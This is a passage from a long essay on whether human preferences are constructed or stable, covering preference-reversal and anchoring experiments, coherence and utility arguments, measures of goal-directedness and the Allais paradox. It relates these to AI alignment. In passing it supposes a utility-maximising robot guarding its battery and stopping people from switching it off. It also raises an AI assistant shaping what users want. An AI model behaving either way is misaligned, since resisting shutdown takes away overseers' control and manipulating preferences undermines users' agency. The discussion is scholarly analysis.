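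Much of the research behind this view comes from the psychologists Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and Amos Tversky. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic quotes a comparison with three baseball umpires. One calls the pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says "they ain't nothing till I call them". Slovic thinks the evidence fits the third umpire best, at least for options that are complex, important and perhaps unfamiliar, such as careers, houses and surgical treatments. The claim doesn't cover everything a person wants, so the parent's plain wish that her child be safe may exist before she makes any choice.

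### Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on the other

Decision theorists normally assume that a person's ranking of two options doesn't depend on the method we use to find it out. Weighing works like this, since a pan balance and a sliding scale put two objects in the same order. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested the assumption on the floor of the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, with pairs of bets like this one:

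| Bet | Possible win | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 12 chips (11 chances in 12) | 24 chips (1 chance in 12) |
| Long shot | 79 chips (2 chances in 12) | 5 chips (10 chances in 12) |

A chip was worth 25 cents, and either bet would win a gambler nine chips on average. The gamblers first chose between the bets and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. They chose the two bets about equally often, but put the higher price on the long shot about 88 per cent of the time. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87 per cent wanted more money for the long shot. Psychologists call this a preference reversal.

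Suppose a gambler prefers the safer of two bets but values it at 8 chips and the long shot at 12. If he holds the long shot, he will swap it for the safer bet, sell that for 8 chips and buy the long shot back for 12. He then has the bet he started with and four fewer chips. Lichtenstein and Slovic found that some people persisted in such answers and could be made to hand over money repeatedly without ever playing a bet.

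In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), the economists David Grether and Charles Plott wrote that preference reversal suggested "no optimization principles of any sort lie behind even the simplest of human choices". They listed thirteen reasons the result might be irrelevant to economics and designed experiments to test them. They paid people more for taking care, let them say they were indifferent, and controlled for the order of the questions and for what people had already won. They also had economists run the sessions, in case people behaved oddly around psychologists. To their surprise, the reversals remained. Other economists then raised the payoffs or laid the money on the desk in front of participants. Laying out the money made reversals somewhat less common, but many people still reversed their preferences.

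A reversal could mean that people's preferences are circular, or that choosing and pricing produce different rankings. In 1990 Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman separated the two explanations by adding a sum of money that lay between a person's two prices. The gambler above, for example, would also choose between each bet and 10 chips. If he takes the long shot over the 10 chips and the 10 chips over the safer bet, his choices are circular, since he has already chosen the safer bet over the long shot. If he takes the 10 chips over the long shot, he has overpriced the long shot relative to his choices. Only 10 per cent of the reversals were circular. Nearly two thirds came solely from people overpricing the long shot.

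This gives some support to the view that people's choices are transitive. But choices and prices still rank the same bets differently, and the axioms don't determine which ranking is the person's preference relation. "Overpricing" here means only that the price is too high to fit the choices, and the mistake could equally be in the choices.

The psychologists' explanation is that people set a price by starting from the prize, since both are sums of money, and adjusting downwards, usually by too little. If that is right, prizes that aren't money should produce fewer reversals. With prizes such as cinema passes and restaurant dinners, the rate of reversals fell from 41 to 24 per cent. Reversals also occur without gambling. When people chose between $1,600 in a year and a half and $2,500 in five years, 74 per cent took the earlier payment, yet 75 per cent put a higher price on the later one.

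When people choose, they also tend to favour the option that does best on whatever feature seems most important. In one experiment, 67 per cent of people chose a road-safety programme that saved more lives over one that cost less for each life saved. Other groups saw the same two programmes with one figure missing, and filled in a number that would make the programmes equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4 per cent of them would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. Slovic suggests that choosing leads people to look for a reason they can defend, and that saving more lives is easy to defend. Unlike the hospital administrator, who paid two different prices for a life when answering the same question, these groups gave very different prices because the researchers asked in two ways.

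### Bids that follow a social security number

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, describe the experiment with social security numbers that Armstrong and Mindermann use as an example of human error. Ariely and his colleagues showed 55 business students six products with an average retail price of about $70. For each product, the students wrote down whether they would buy it at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then the most they would pay. Some answers could lead to a real purchase, under rules that made it best to answer honestly.

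| Product | Average bid, lowest fifth of numbers | Average bid, highest fifth of numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |
| Design book | $12.82 | $30.00 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 |

Yet more than 95 per cent of the students valued the keyboard above the trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one. The researchers call this pattern coherent arbitrariness, because the students ranked the goods sensibly but the amounts they would pay were haphazard. They suggest that a student begins with a range of acceptable prices, say $5 to $30 for the ordinary wine. If her digits are 25, the range doesn't settle whether to buy at $25, and she says yes for whatever reason. Her later bids then have to be consistent with that answer, so she must value the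 better wine at more than $25 too.

The students might have taken the number as a hint about quality, or not thought enough about what a trackball was worth to them. In another experiment, people therefore put a price on an unpleasant noise they had just heard through headphones. Those first asked whether they would hear it again for 50 cents demanded an average of 60 cents, compared with 40 cents for those first asked about 10 cents. Both groups demanded more for longer noises. The gap between them didn't close over nine rounds, even though people kept hearing the noise.

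In another experiment, people said how much they would have to be paid to listen to noises of different lengths, one after another. Those who started with a 100-second noise asked for $3.78 on average, and those who started with a 600-second noise asked for $5.16. Both groups then priced a 300-second noise. The first group asked for $5.56 and the second only $3.65, because the first was adjusting up from its price for a shorter noise and the second was adjusting down from its price for a longer one.

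Later attempts to repeat these findings have had mixed results. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, used the same procedure and found only very weak effects on the value of ordinary goods and none on that of lotteries. Several other teams found weaker effects than the original. We therefore shouldn't assume that an irrelevant number can usually triple what people will pay. The evidence for preference reversals is much firmer, since they survived repeated attempts by sceptics to remove them.

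### Consistent answers from an arbitrary start

Even if large effects are rare, the experiments show that a consistency test can establish little. In an auction version, the researchers again first mentioned a low or a high sum, and people then bid the payment they would need to listen to the noise.

| Sum mentioned first | Average bid for 10 seconds | For 30 seconds | For 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
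| 10 cents | 24 cents | 38 cents | 67 cents |
| $1 | 47 cents | $1.32 | $2.11 |

A person whose bids matched either row would look reasonable. We could fit a utility function to her answers, and she could pass GARP or any similar test, even though she might have asked for three times as much after a different opening question. Ariely and colleagues point out that someone who remembered all her earlier choices and accepted transitivity would never violate it. Her consistency would come from her memory and her wish not to contradict herself. The money-pump arguments give her a reason to stick to her first answer, but not to think it was right.

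When people ranked the noise among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk, their social security numbers made no difference to where they put it. They seem to have known how much they disliked it compared with other nuisances, but not how much money would make up for it. Arbitrary numbers can also affect trades that don't involve money. In one experiment, people chose between an unpleasant noise and a drink of vinegar mixed with Gatorade. Those first asked about one minute of noise would put up with 82 seconds on average to avoid the drink, and those first asked about three minutes would put up with 162 seconds. So people's rates of exchange between different things are less settled than their likes and dislikes, and a utility function has to include both.

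A defender of incomplete preferences could say that we should expect this. If a woman has no preference between a bottle of wine and any sum from $5 to $30, an irrelevant number can tip her either way without making her irrational. This explains the wine well but the casino less well. If the gamblers simply had no preference between the two bets, they should have reversed in both directions about equally often. But the percentages imply that at most about one in nine of those who chose the long shot put a higher price on the safer bet, compared with 87 per cent who reversed the other way, so the method of asking was pushing them in a particular direction.

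### What experience brings out

Plott later proposed that people do have stable preferences but have to discover them. On this view, someone facing an unfamiliar task answers impulsively at first, and with practice, feedback and real incentives her choices come to reflect what she wanted all along. If so, the casino gamblers and the students with headphones were still at the first stage, and we shouldn't judge a person's preferences by her first attempt at an odd question.

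Some evidence supports him. Two teams of economists ran experiments in which people traded repeatedly, saw the results and paid heavily for inconsistency. Slovic reports that the reversals eventually disappeared under these conditions. Collins and James (2015) describe the finding by James Cox and Grether, one of the two teams, more cautiously, saying that reversals became less frequent.

But if we fine people for contradicting themselves, they may learn to be consistent without discovering what they prefer. To tell the two apart, we could start people off with different irrelevant numbers and see whether experience brings them to the same place. In the auction for noises, bids converged within each group of six to eight people, but the groups first asked about a high sum and those first asked about a low one stayed apart. That counts against Plott's view for unpleasant noises, though nine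 rounds in a laboratory provide much less experience than a lifetime of shopping. The weak results of Fudenberg and colleagues may mean that people come to an experiment already knowing roughly what ordinary goods are worth to them.

A preference can also be new without being arbitrary. Paul de Font-Reaulx's *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2023) argues that human values have a rational structure which generates further values, so we can infer some of what a person values from her other values as well as from her behaviour. For example, a parent who has never heard of a carbon monoxide alarm will want one as soon as she learns what the gas does. She forms the preference on the spot, but anyone who knew what she cared about could have predicted it.

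This seems right about many preferences, including the students' preference for a better wine over a worse one. It explains less about how much they would pay for the wine. The parent can conclude from her concern for her child that an alarm is worth having, but not, from that concern alone, whether to pay £20 or £200 for one. To work that out, she would already need to know how much she values safety relative to other things, and people in the experiments were most open to influence on that kind of judgement.

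### Looking for the rational agent inside

Many economists who accept the psychologists' findings still want to advise people according to each person's own preferences. They often treat inconsistencies as errors and try to work out what the person would have chosen without them. The economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticise this practice, which they call preference purification. They argue that economists who do this treat a human being as a perfectly rational agent inside a psychological shell that distorts the agent's choices. Nobody has given a psychological account of this inner agent, or shown that a person's preferences would be consistent without the errors.

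To purify the gambler's preferences, we could trust his choice between the bets and correct his prices, or trust his prices and correct his choice. We could also call the bets equally good because their average winnings are the same, but that would replace his attitude to risk with a rule of ours. He understood both bets and believed nothing false about them, so it is hard to say what his mistake was.

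The criticism is less persuasive where someone has made a factual mistake. If Fred asks for box A because he wrongly thinks it contains the diamond, we can correct him by assuming only that he wants the diamond, without supposing that he has a complete and consistent ranking of everything. Ariely and colleagues distinguish revealed preferences from "true" ones, arguing that a bid that follows a social security number can't reveal a true preference. That is a fair complaint about the bid, but it doesn't show that the student has a true price for the wine in her mind.

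### Values behind preferences

If preferences are put together when a question calls for them, we can ask what people make them from. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, answer that people build them from reasons and values. Values such as honesty, beauty and health have more content than a bare ranking, because they describe a thing as well as praising it. The researchers propose modelling a decision in three stages:

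1. Evaluate: the person judges each option separately by each value that bears on it.
2. Commensurate: she weighs these judgements against each other, in a way that depends on the context, and ranks the options as far as she can.
3. Decide: she acts on the ranking, which may have gaps in it.

In one of their examples, someone must either stay in a democracy where she is at severe risk of poverty or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may have no trouble with the first stage but get stuck at the second. But when she buys groceries, she readily trades quality against cost. People don't have to go through the three stages every time, since they also act from habit.

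We can use the model to describe a preference reversal. Suppose the gambler scores the safer bet 9 for its chance of winning and 2 for its prize, and scores the long shot 2 for its chance and 9 for its prize. If he gives the chance a weight of 0.6 and the prize 0.4 when choosing, the safer bet comes out ahead by 6.2 to 4.8. If naming a price reverses the weights, the long shot scores higher by the same margin, even though he still judges each bet's chance and prize the same way.

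A model that lets the weights vary freely can fit any behaviour, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest limiting it by assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. On this assumption, many biases look like reasonable shortcuts, and an observer should rely more on decisions a person took longer over. The researchers think, but haven't proved, that the assumption may also answer Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that we can't infer what people want from their behaviour, because it constrains human error in a way that rules out perverse explanations.

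Knowing people's reasons also helps when circumstances change. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, gives an example from American law, which once gave landowners control of all the air above their land. After the invention of the aeroplane, Congress made the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld this. The revision was sensible because the old rule's purpose had little to do with aircraft. Someone who knew that people preferred unlimited ownership, but not why, couldn't have worked that out.

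Sotala suggests that values are concepts to which people have attached good or bad feelings because of past rewards, and that these feelings shift with the situation. A rat that dislikes very salty food will start to want it when it is short of salt, even before tasting it in that state. A woman walking home alone at night may feel averse to a street she likes by day. In the forum post *Contra “Strong Coherence”*, DragonGod goes further and describes values as "contextual influences on decision making" rather than fixed goals that a person pursues everywhere, but calls this low-confidence speculation. A commenter replies that the two views are closer than they seem, since people with such values will still remove conflicts they notice among the things they care about. They can do that without adopting one utility function for their whole lives, and might refuse to adopt one because it would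 mean giving up some of what they now value.

This seems to describe most parents better than either a single fixed ranking or a set of preferences invented from moment to moment. A mother may be strict about road safety and relaxed about climbing trees, and never compare the two until a friend points out the difference. She may then change one rule or both. Her decision will partly depend on how the friend put it, but she already cared about the child, and that limits what she could decide.

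If people form their preferences in the act of choosing, whoever asks them to choose has some responsibility for the answer. The philosopher Douglas MacLean made this point about doctors, who are supposed to inform their patients and then respect their wishes. If the patient forms those wishes while the doctor is explaining the options, the doctor is helping to create them and has to avoid dominating the patient. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) raises the same difficulty for AI systems. If we judge a system only by whether it satisfies the preferences people express, we can't distinguish one that respects their agency from one that has shaped what they want.

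Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate these standards. An assistant's standards would presumably have to limit how it may influence the person it helps. Setting those limits means deciding which changes in a person's values are legitimate, and the researchers acknowledge that it isn't obvious how to do that.

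## Does maximising a utility function rule out any behaviour?

The AI researcher Rohin Shah shows in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* that whatever an agent does, it maximises some utility function. This is true even of people who make up their preferences as they go, who might seem bound to violate expected utility theory eventually. If Shah is right, we can't infer anything about what someone will do or what she cares about just from knowing that she maximises expected utility.

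### A robot that only twitches

Shah was answering an argument like Omohundro's, that a very intelligent AI would fix its own inconsistencies and so look to us like an agent that maximises expected utility. Many people think such agents are dangerous, so they expect any very intelligent AI to be dangerous.

To show the gap in this argument, Shah constructs a utility function that fits any agent. Let h be everything that has happened so far, and let a be an action the agent could take next. Then

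U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would in fact do a after h, and 0 if it wouldn't.

The agent gets 1 at every step, and it would have got less by behaving in any other way. Suppose a robot twitches, rests and twitches again because somebody wired its motors that way. Its total is 3, whereas resting throughout would have given it 1. So it maximises this function, though nobody would say it cared about anything. A robot that wanted to twitch as much as possible might guard its battery and stop people switching it off. This robot does neither, and if somebody switches it off, it still gets 1 at every step for lying still.

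The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms restrict how an agent can rank lotteries, so the theorem isn't empty. But an observer sees only what the agent does. Shah points out that when the results of its actions are certain, the axioms require only a transitive ranking. We can construct such a ranking for any behaviour by placing the history the agent chose above those it could have chosen instead.

By the same construction, the traveller who paid to go in a circle from Memphis can count as maximising utility, since it may have liked the round trip. Katja Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) gives the example of an airline that boasts of having money-pumped a customer by selling her a flight to Paris and another home. A parent's utility function could also give 1 to exactly what she does for her child and 0 to everything else, whether she is devoted or negligent.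 This is one of the perverse explanations that Armstrong and Mindermann couldn't rule out by appealing to simplicity.

### Maurice's holidays

Philosophers had already met the problem. In 1991 John Broome described a man called Maurice, who has these preferences about his holidays:

| The choice | What Maurice prefers | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Rome or mountaineering | Rome | Mountaineering frightens him |
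| Home or Rome | Home | Sightseeing bores him |
| Mountaineering or home | Mountaineering | Staying at home would be cowardly |

His preferences seem to run in a circle. But Maurice can reply that staying at home is really two outcomes. If he could have gone to Rome, staying at home is pleasant, and if he could have gone mountaineering, it is cowardly. His ranking is then

home (having turned down Rome) ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home (having turned down mountaineering),

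and the circle has disappeared.

This seems fair to Maurice, just as it seemed fair to say that Sen's guest, who stayed at home after his host offered him cocaine, hadn't changed his tastes. But we could do the same for anyone. If we describe the result of every choice as "A, having turned down B", no outcome appears in two different choices, so no cycle can form. We also can't show that Maurice is inconsistent by offering him a choice between his two ways of staying at home, because he wouldn't then be turning down Rome or the mountains. So transitivity doesn't rule out anything he could do.

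### Counting only how things end

One way to give the theory some content is to restrict what utility can depend on. *Coherence of Caches and Agents* does this with a number game. A player starts with a whole number from 0 to 99 and has ten turns. On each turn she does one of four things:

- She doubles the number if it is divisible by 5, and otherwise leaves it alone.
- She adds 2.
- She subtracts 1.
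- She halves the number if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds 1.

A move that would take the number below 0 or above 99 has no effect. Every number has a score, but only the score of the final number counts.

An efficient player calculates and stores the value of each number on each turn, meaning the best final score she can still reach from it. From 23 she can go to 23, 25, 22 or 70, so the value of 23 on turn 5 must equal the highest of those four numbers' values on turn 6. If she has stored 40, 55, 31 and 62 for them, the value of 23 on turn 5 must be 62. If she has stored 80 for it instead, her values contradict one another. We can tell this without knowing the final scores, because no set of scores could make all five values correct.

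Similar reasoning applies to choices. Suppose an agent cares only about which food it ends up with, and always swaps a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza and a pizza for a cookie, although it could keep what it has. If each swap is an improvement, a carrot is worth more to the agent than a cookie, a pizza more than a carrot, and a cookie more than a pizza, which is impossible. The agent could instead value all three equally, but the post assumes that an agent chooses at random between equally good options, so it would sometimes keep what it has. Under that assumption, no utility function of the final state fits this agent.

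The contradictions disappear if the steps along the way can have utility. If the player gets 18 points just for holding 23 on turn 5, then 80 is the right value, because 18 + 62 = 80. We can make any stored values correct in this way. The post concludes that coherence constrains long-range planning, whereas even a rock maximises some utility function over short-term outcomes. The post leaves out probability and agents that are only roughly consistent.

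Counting only the final state suits a chess player, who will happily lose her queen if she wins the game, but it suits a parent badly, because she wants her child to be safe throughout childhood and not just at the end of it. Ngo's *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) describes a writer who wants at least one person to read her book every year for a thousand years. The state of the world in the final year may not show whether she succeeded, since records can be lost or forged. Shah suggested to Ngo the example of a musician who wants to play a whole song and wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing she had already played the rest. No theorem requires an agent to care only about states, so anyone who imposes this restriction has to argue for it on other grounds.

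Ngo also points out that even if utility can depend only on the state of the world, the world isn't in quite the same state when a traveller returns to where she started. She is older and remembers the journey, so strictly speaking she hasn't gone in a circle. We usually ignore such differences. If you refuse an ice cream and accept one a second later, we don't assume you wanted an ice cream together with the memory of having refused one. But to ignore some differences and not others, we need a view about which ones matter.

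### Differences that shouldn't matter

Broome's solution is that rationality sometimes requires indifference. We should treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If avoiding cowardice is a good reason to go mountaineering, Maurice's two ways of staying at home are different outcomes and his preferences are consistent. If it isn't, the two ways of staying at home are the same outcome and his preferences are circular.

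Broome's rule lets transitivity rule out some preferences again, but to apply it we have to judge which differences are worth caring about, and that is a judgement about what to want. Defenders of expected utility therefore have to give up what Omohundro and Yudkowsky wanted, which was to fault an agent by its own values without telling it what to want. Broome concluded that people who follow David Hume in thinking that reason can't criticise our basic desires aren't entitled to demand consistency either, because unless we require people to be indifferent between some options, consistency rules nothing out.

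A less demanding version of the rule would let Maurice decide whether the two ways of staying at home are relevantly different. If he admits that cowardice never crossed his mind until we accused him of having circular preferences, we have some reason to call him inconsistent by his own standards. But we would have to trust what he told us, so a strict follower of Samuelson couldn't use this test. It also wouldn't work on the twitching robot, which can't answer questions.

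For AI systems, we could count two histories as different only if someone who builds or trains such systems might care which one happens. Nobody cares whether a robot twitches in one random pattern or another, so no utility function could then favour the pattern it actually produces. This seems sensible, but it relies on facts about what engineers want, which we can't get from the axioms.

### Conflict on the inside

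Grace accepts that any behaviour could be coherent, but thinks this matters less than people suppose. An agent's coherence depends on its actual preferences and beliefs, and making up a utility function that fits its behaviour doesn't show that it has those preferences. She compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy there, while the other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but we expect the second couple to settle their argument eventually and drive off.

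Her more realistic example is an assistant program that offers to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then agrees to pay $7 for a membership with morning classes, and finally accepts a $1 discount for limiting the membership to evenings. It now pays $6 for something no better than the $5 membership. The program may have wanted this series of deals. But if it wants its user to have a good membership and to have money, and has weighed the two differently each time, it has a reason to change. Its makers also have a reason to change it, and a less wasteful program might replace it. A training process that grades systems on their results will also tend to remove those that make trades like these.

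Grace guesses that this pressure makes agents more goal-directed as well as more consistent. If a creature is indifferent about trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one, it is more likely to settle on twelve than to start caring about some complicated sequence of trades. It will then waste less and get more of what it wanted. She doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is, and notes that humans still make the Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years. She is also unsure whether an incoherent creature should, by its own standards, want to become coherent.

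Shah's reply showed that the two agreed on much. He accepted that an agent with some drive towards certain outcomes may come to pursue them more consistently. He objected to inferring from an agent's intelligence alone that it cares about anything. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, a summary of the dispute, also accepts that coherence does not logically rule out any behaviour.

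Ngo objected, in a comment on Grace's essay, that nobody knows what it means for an agent in the real world to maximise expected utility. Grace appeals to inner preferences, but she describes a preference as a tendency to favour some outcomes over others in a range of circumstances. This describes behaviour, so Shah's construction is a problem for it too. Ngo compared utility to the health points in video games, where a character dies when the points reach zero. Health points clearly have something to do with health, and we could prove theorems about them, but somebody who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would make a poor liver. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo replied that a good theory of health points could still greatly help doctors decide which patients to treat first. Ngo agreed, and compared this with how economists use utilities.

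Ngo gave two definitions of coherence, one for agents that care about states of the world and another for agents that care about whole histories. In a note added to *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, he says he is no longer confident that these definitions are useful, though he stands by the general argument.

His doubt is hard to answer when the agent is an AI system whose internal workings nobody understands. It has less force for people, because we can often tell that someone is in conflict without a full theory of preference. We know the second couple disagree because we can listen to them. A parent who keeps changing her mind about letting her child cycle to school can tell us she is torn between the child's safety and independence, and we can watch her try to settle it.

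### Goals that help us predict

In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez suggests that a system is goal-directed if the most efficient way to predict it is to treat it as pursuing a goal. This test needs no access to the system's inner states. We could predict a chess program's next move by working through its code on paper, but it is much quicker to ask what we would do if we wanted to win.

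Fernandez also measures efficiency by the length of a computer program. To predict the twitching robot, a program only has to print its pattern of twitches. Another program could model the whole world and pick whatever action scores highest on Shah's function, but it would be longer and its predictions would be no better. The length depends partly on the programming language, since a built-in command for planning would shorten explanations in terms of goals. But for any two languages, the difference in length can't exceed a fixed limit. Armstrong and Mindermann showed, though, that we can't work out which goal a system has from program length alone.

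One reader of the essay objects that many people predict their laptops best by imagining that the laptop wants something, and asks whether those people should worry that it will take over the world. Fernandez had conceded that his first kind of efficiency depends on who is making the prediction, so he could say that the laptop is goal-directed for those people but not for an engineer. Another reader points out that we would have to work out much of a system's behaviour before we could tell which way of predicting it was best. The test may therefore be little help in forecasting what a new AI system will do.

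*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, turns a similar idea into a numerical measure. Their example is a mouse that may or may not be trying to reach some cheese. We choose a candidate utility function, such as one that assigns 1 to reaching the cheese and 0 to missing it. We then predict the mouse's moves by assuming that the probability of each move is proportional to e raised to the power of β times its expected utility, and choose the β that predicts best. The mouse's score is how much better these predictions are than guessing at random.

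Suppose the mouse can smell whether the cheese is to its left or its right, makes a single move, and goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best β makes the probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, whereas random guessing would give 0.5 to each. Measured in bits, the average improvement is

0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.28.

A mouse that always goes the right way scores 1, one that does so 95 per cent of the time scores 0.71, and one that moves at random scores 0. If the mouse can't affect whether it gets the cheese, every move has the same utility and the model does no better than guessing. A stone therefore scores 0 for seeking cheese. But if the candidate is Shah's function, the model predicts each of the robot's twitches with certainty, and the robot gets the highest possible score. The score measures how well a particular goal explains what an agent does, but we still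 have to decide which goals are worth testing.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that scores like these describe only how well the mouse fits the model somebody has chosen for it, and don't measure an objective property of the mouse. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, something yellow or an end to its hunger, and all four goals may predict the same run. The modelling gets much harder with a second mouse. If each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, the causal diagram contains a loop, and the time needed to solve the resulting game grows exponentially with the number of options.

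Some of their objections are less convincing. One is that if there is no cheese, a mouse wandering at random is as goal-directed towards cheese as any other mouse. That is true, but only because every mouse then scores 0, which seems right. They mention that one could separate what an agent wants from what it can do by first estimating its abilities and then asking how fully it uses them. This would help to distinguish a mouse that doesn't want the cheese from one that can't find it.

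Another way to find a system's goal is to look inside it. Rajcic and Søgaard tested this by training up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then training classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance, and the researchers conclude that goals aren't directly encoded in the weights. But a network's weights determine everything it does, and someone who ran it on a few examples could probably tell which task it had learned, so the classifiers seem to have missed information that was there. Rajcic and Søgaard also cite more interesting evidence from a study of mice whose brains kept track of how far they had got through a task. The mice apparently didn't need to represent a particular goal to reach it.

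Rajcic and Søgaard trace the behavioural approach to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who observed that we can predict a thing's behaviour from its physics, from its design, or by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He called the last of these the intentional stance, and held that to have beliefs and desires just is to be something whose behaviour we can reliably predict this way. His own version of the twitching robot was a lectern described as believing that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wanting above all to stay there. The description fits everything the lectern does, but it doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't predict from knowing that lecterns are heavy.

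Rajcic and Søgaard infer that several accounts of what a system wants can be equally correct if each predicts well in its own context, and that we should therefore give up on measuring goals objectively. Dennett himself, however, thought that whether someone has a belief is an objective matter, although we can only discern it by taking the intentional stance. His view seems right about the mouse. Its score depends on the candidate goal, much as a speed depends on the point of reference, but once we have named the goal, the score isn't a matter of opinion.

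We can also tell possible goals apart by changing the situation. We can put down a piece of yellow soap and see whether the mouse runs to it. We can offer a parent the pill that makes her certain her child is safe, which she would take if that belief were all she wanted. But no number of such tests could distinguish every pair of goals we might invent.

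## Do people regard their own inconsistencies as mistakes?

When a person's choices seem to conflict, researchers can show her the conflict and let her change whatever she likes. If she corrects it, expected utility theory may describe what she would prefer on reflection, even though it misdescribes what she did. If she understands the conflict and stands by her choices, the theory leaves out something she cares about. She needs far less information for this than the reflective view's ideal advisers do, because she only has to understand one conflict at a time.

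### The Allais choices

The French economist Maurice Allais devised the most famous conflict of this kind in the early 1950s. Imagine a lottery with 100 numbered tickets, from which you draw one. You choose between options A and B, and then separately between C and D. In the usual dollar version, the prizes are these:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
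| B | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Option A gives $1 million for certain. Option B gives a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Option C gives an 11 per cent chance of $1 million, and option D gives a 10 per cent chance of $5 million. Many people choose A over B and D over C.

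Suppose such a person maximises expected utility, and write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. If she prefers A to B, then

u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.89u(1) + 0.01u(0),

and taking 0.89u(1) from both sides gives

0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0).

If she prefers D to C, then

0.10u(5) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0),

and taking 0.89u(0) from both sides gives

0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1).

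The two results contradict each other whatever the three utilities are. Caution about money can't explain her choices, because it would only change the utilities.

The conflict comes from the last column of the table, tickets 12 to 100. These tickets pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D, so someone who satisfies independence can ignore them. Without them, the two choices are identical. Savage himself at first preferred A and D. After setting out the tickets in this way, he switched from D to C and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) start from his remark in *When Choices Are Mistakes*.

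Another person might look at the same table and keep both choices. She could say that ending up with nothing is much worse under B than under D, because under B she would have turned down a certain million. Suppose u(0) is 0, u(1) is 0.9 and u(5) is 1, and that getting nothing under B has a utility of −1. Then A has a higher expected utility than B (0.9 against 0.891), and D has a higher expected utility than C (0.1 against 0.099). Her choices therefore maximise expected utility, provided we count getting nothing with regret and getting nothing without it as different outcomes. Experimenters can at least find out whether she cares about that difference, though Broome would ask whether it is reasonable to care.

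### Arguments on both sides

In 1974, Slovic and Tversky gave people questions like Allais's, showed them written arguments for and against their choices, and let them choose again. Few people changed their choices, and many still violated the axiom after reading the case for it. The study had only 29 participants and no real money at stake. Humphrey and Kruse (2024) repeated it with a larger sample and real payments, and people again often kept to choices that violated the axiom.

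*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2024) reviews this work and notes that in both studies, violations were systematic only after people had read the arguments. The arguments may have helped people see why they cared about certainty, but they may also have given people a reason they hadn't had before, just as the method of asking seems to create some preferences in the casino experiments. Arguments about a particular case also have an advantage over arguments for a general rule, because it is easier to imagine losing a certain million than to see why an axiom is compelling. Herweg and colleagues report that people in such studies often find the case for the violation more persuasive.

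### Letting a rule choose

Nielsen and Rehbeck used real payments to test whether people accept the axioms as general rules. They asked 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, whether they wanted each rule to make a later choice for them or preferred to make it themselves. Suppose a participant opted for transitivity and the researchers picked that decision for payment. If she then chose lottery A over B and B over C, the rule would give her A instead of C. If she hadn't opted for it, she would choose between A and C herself. Participants saw the rules as pictures in which coloured circles stood for unknown lotteries with prizes of up to $30, so they had to judge each rule without knowing which lotteries it would apply to.

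Besides transitivity and independence, the researchers tested four other axioms:

- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if you choose A when B and C are also available, you choose A when only B is.
- Stochastic dominance: if one lottery gives you better chances of higher prizes, you choose it.
- Branch independence: if two lotteries have a part in common, replacing that part with something else in both doesn't change your choice. The original Allais choices break this rule, since only the prize on tickets 12 to 100 changes.
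- Consistency: if you choose A over B once, you do so every time.

People might accept such rules to please the researchers, or to save themselves the trouble of choosing. Nielsen and Rehbeck therefore added six control axioms, each the opposite of a real one. For example, the control for transitivity gives C to someone who chose A over B and B over C. Anyone who accepted the real axioms only for those reasons should have accepted the controls too.

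The participants then made 33 choices between lotteries, many of which the researchers had picked because people tend to violate the axioms in them. Finally, each participant saw every conflict between her choices and the rules she had wanted. She could change her choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was. The researchers told her how the rule would have chosen, but not that she ought to follow it. The results, in percentages, were these:

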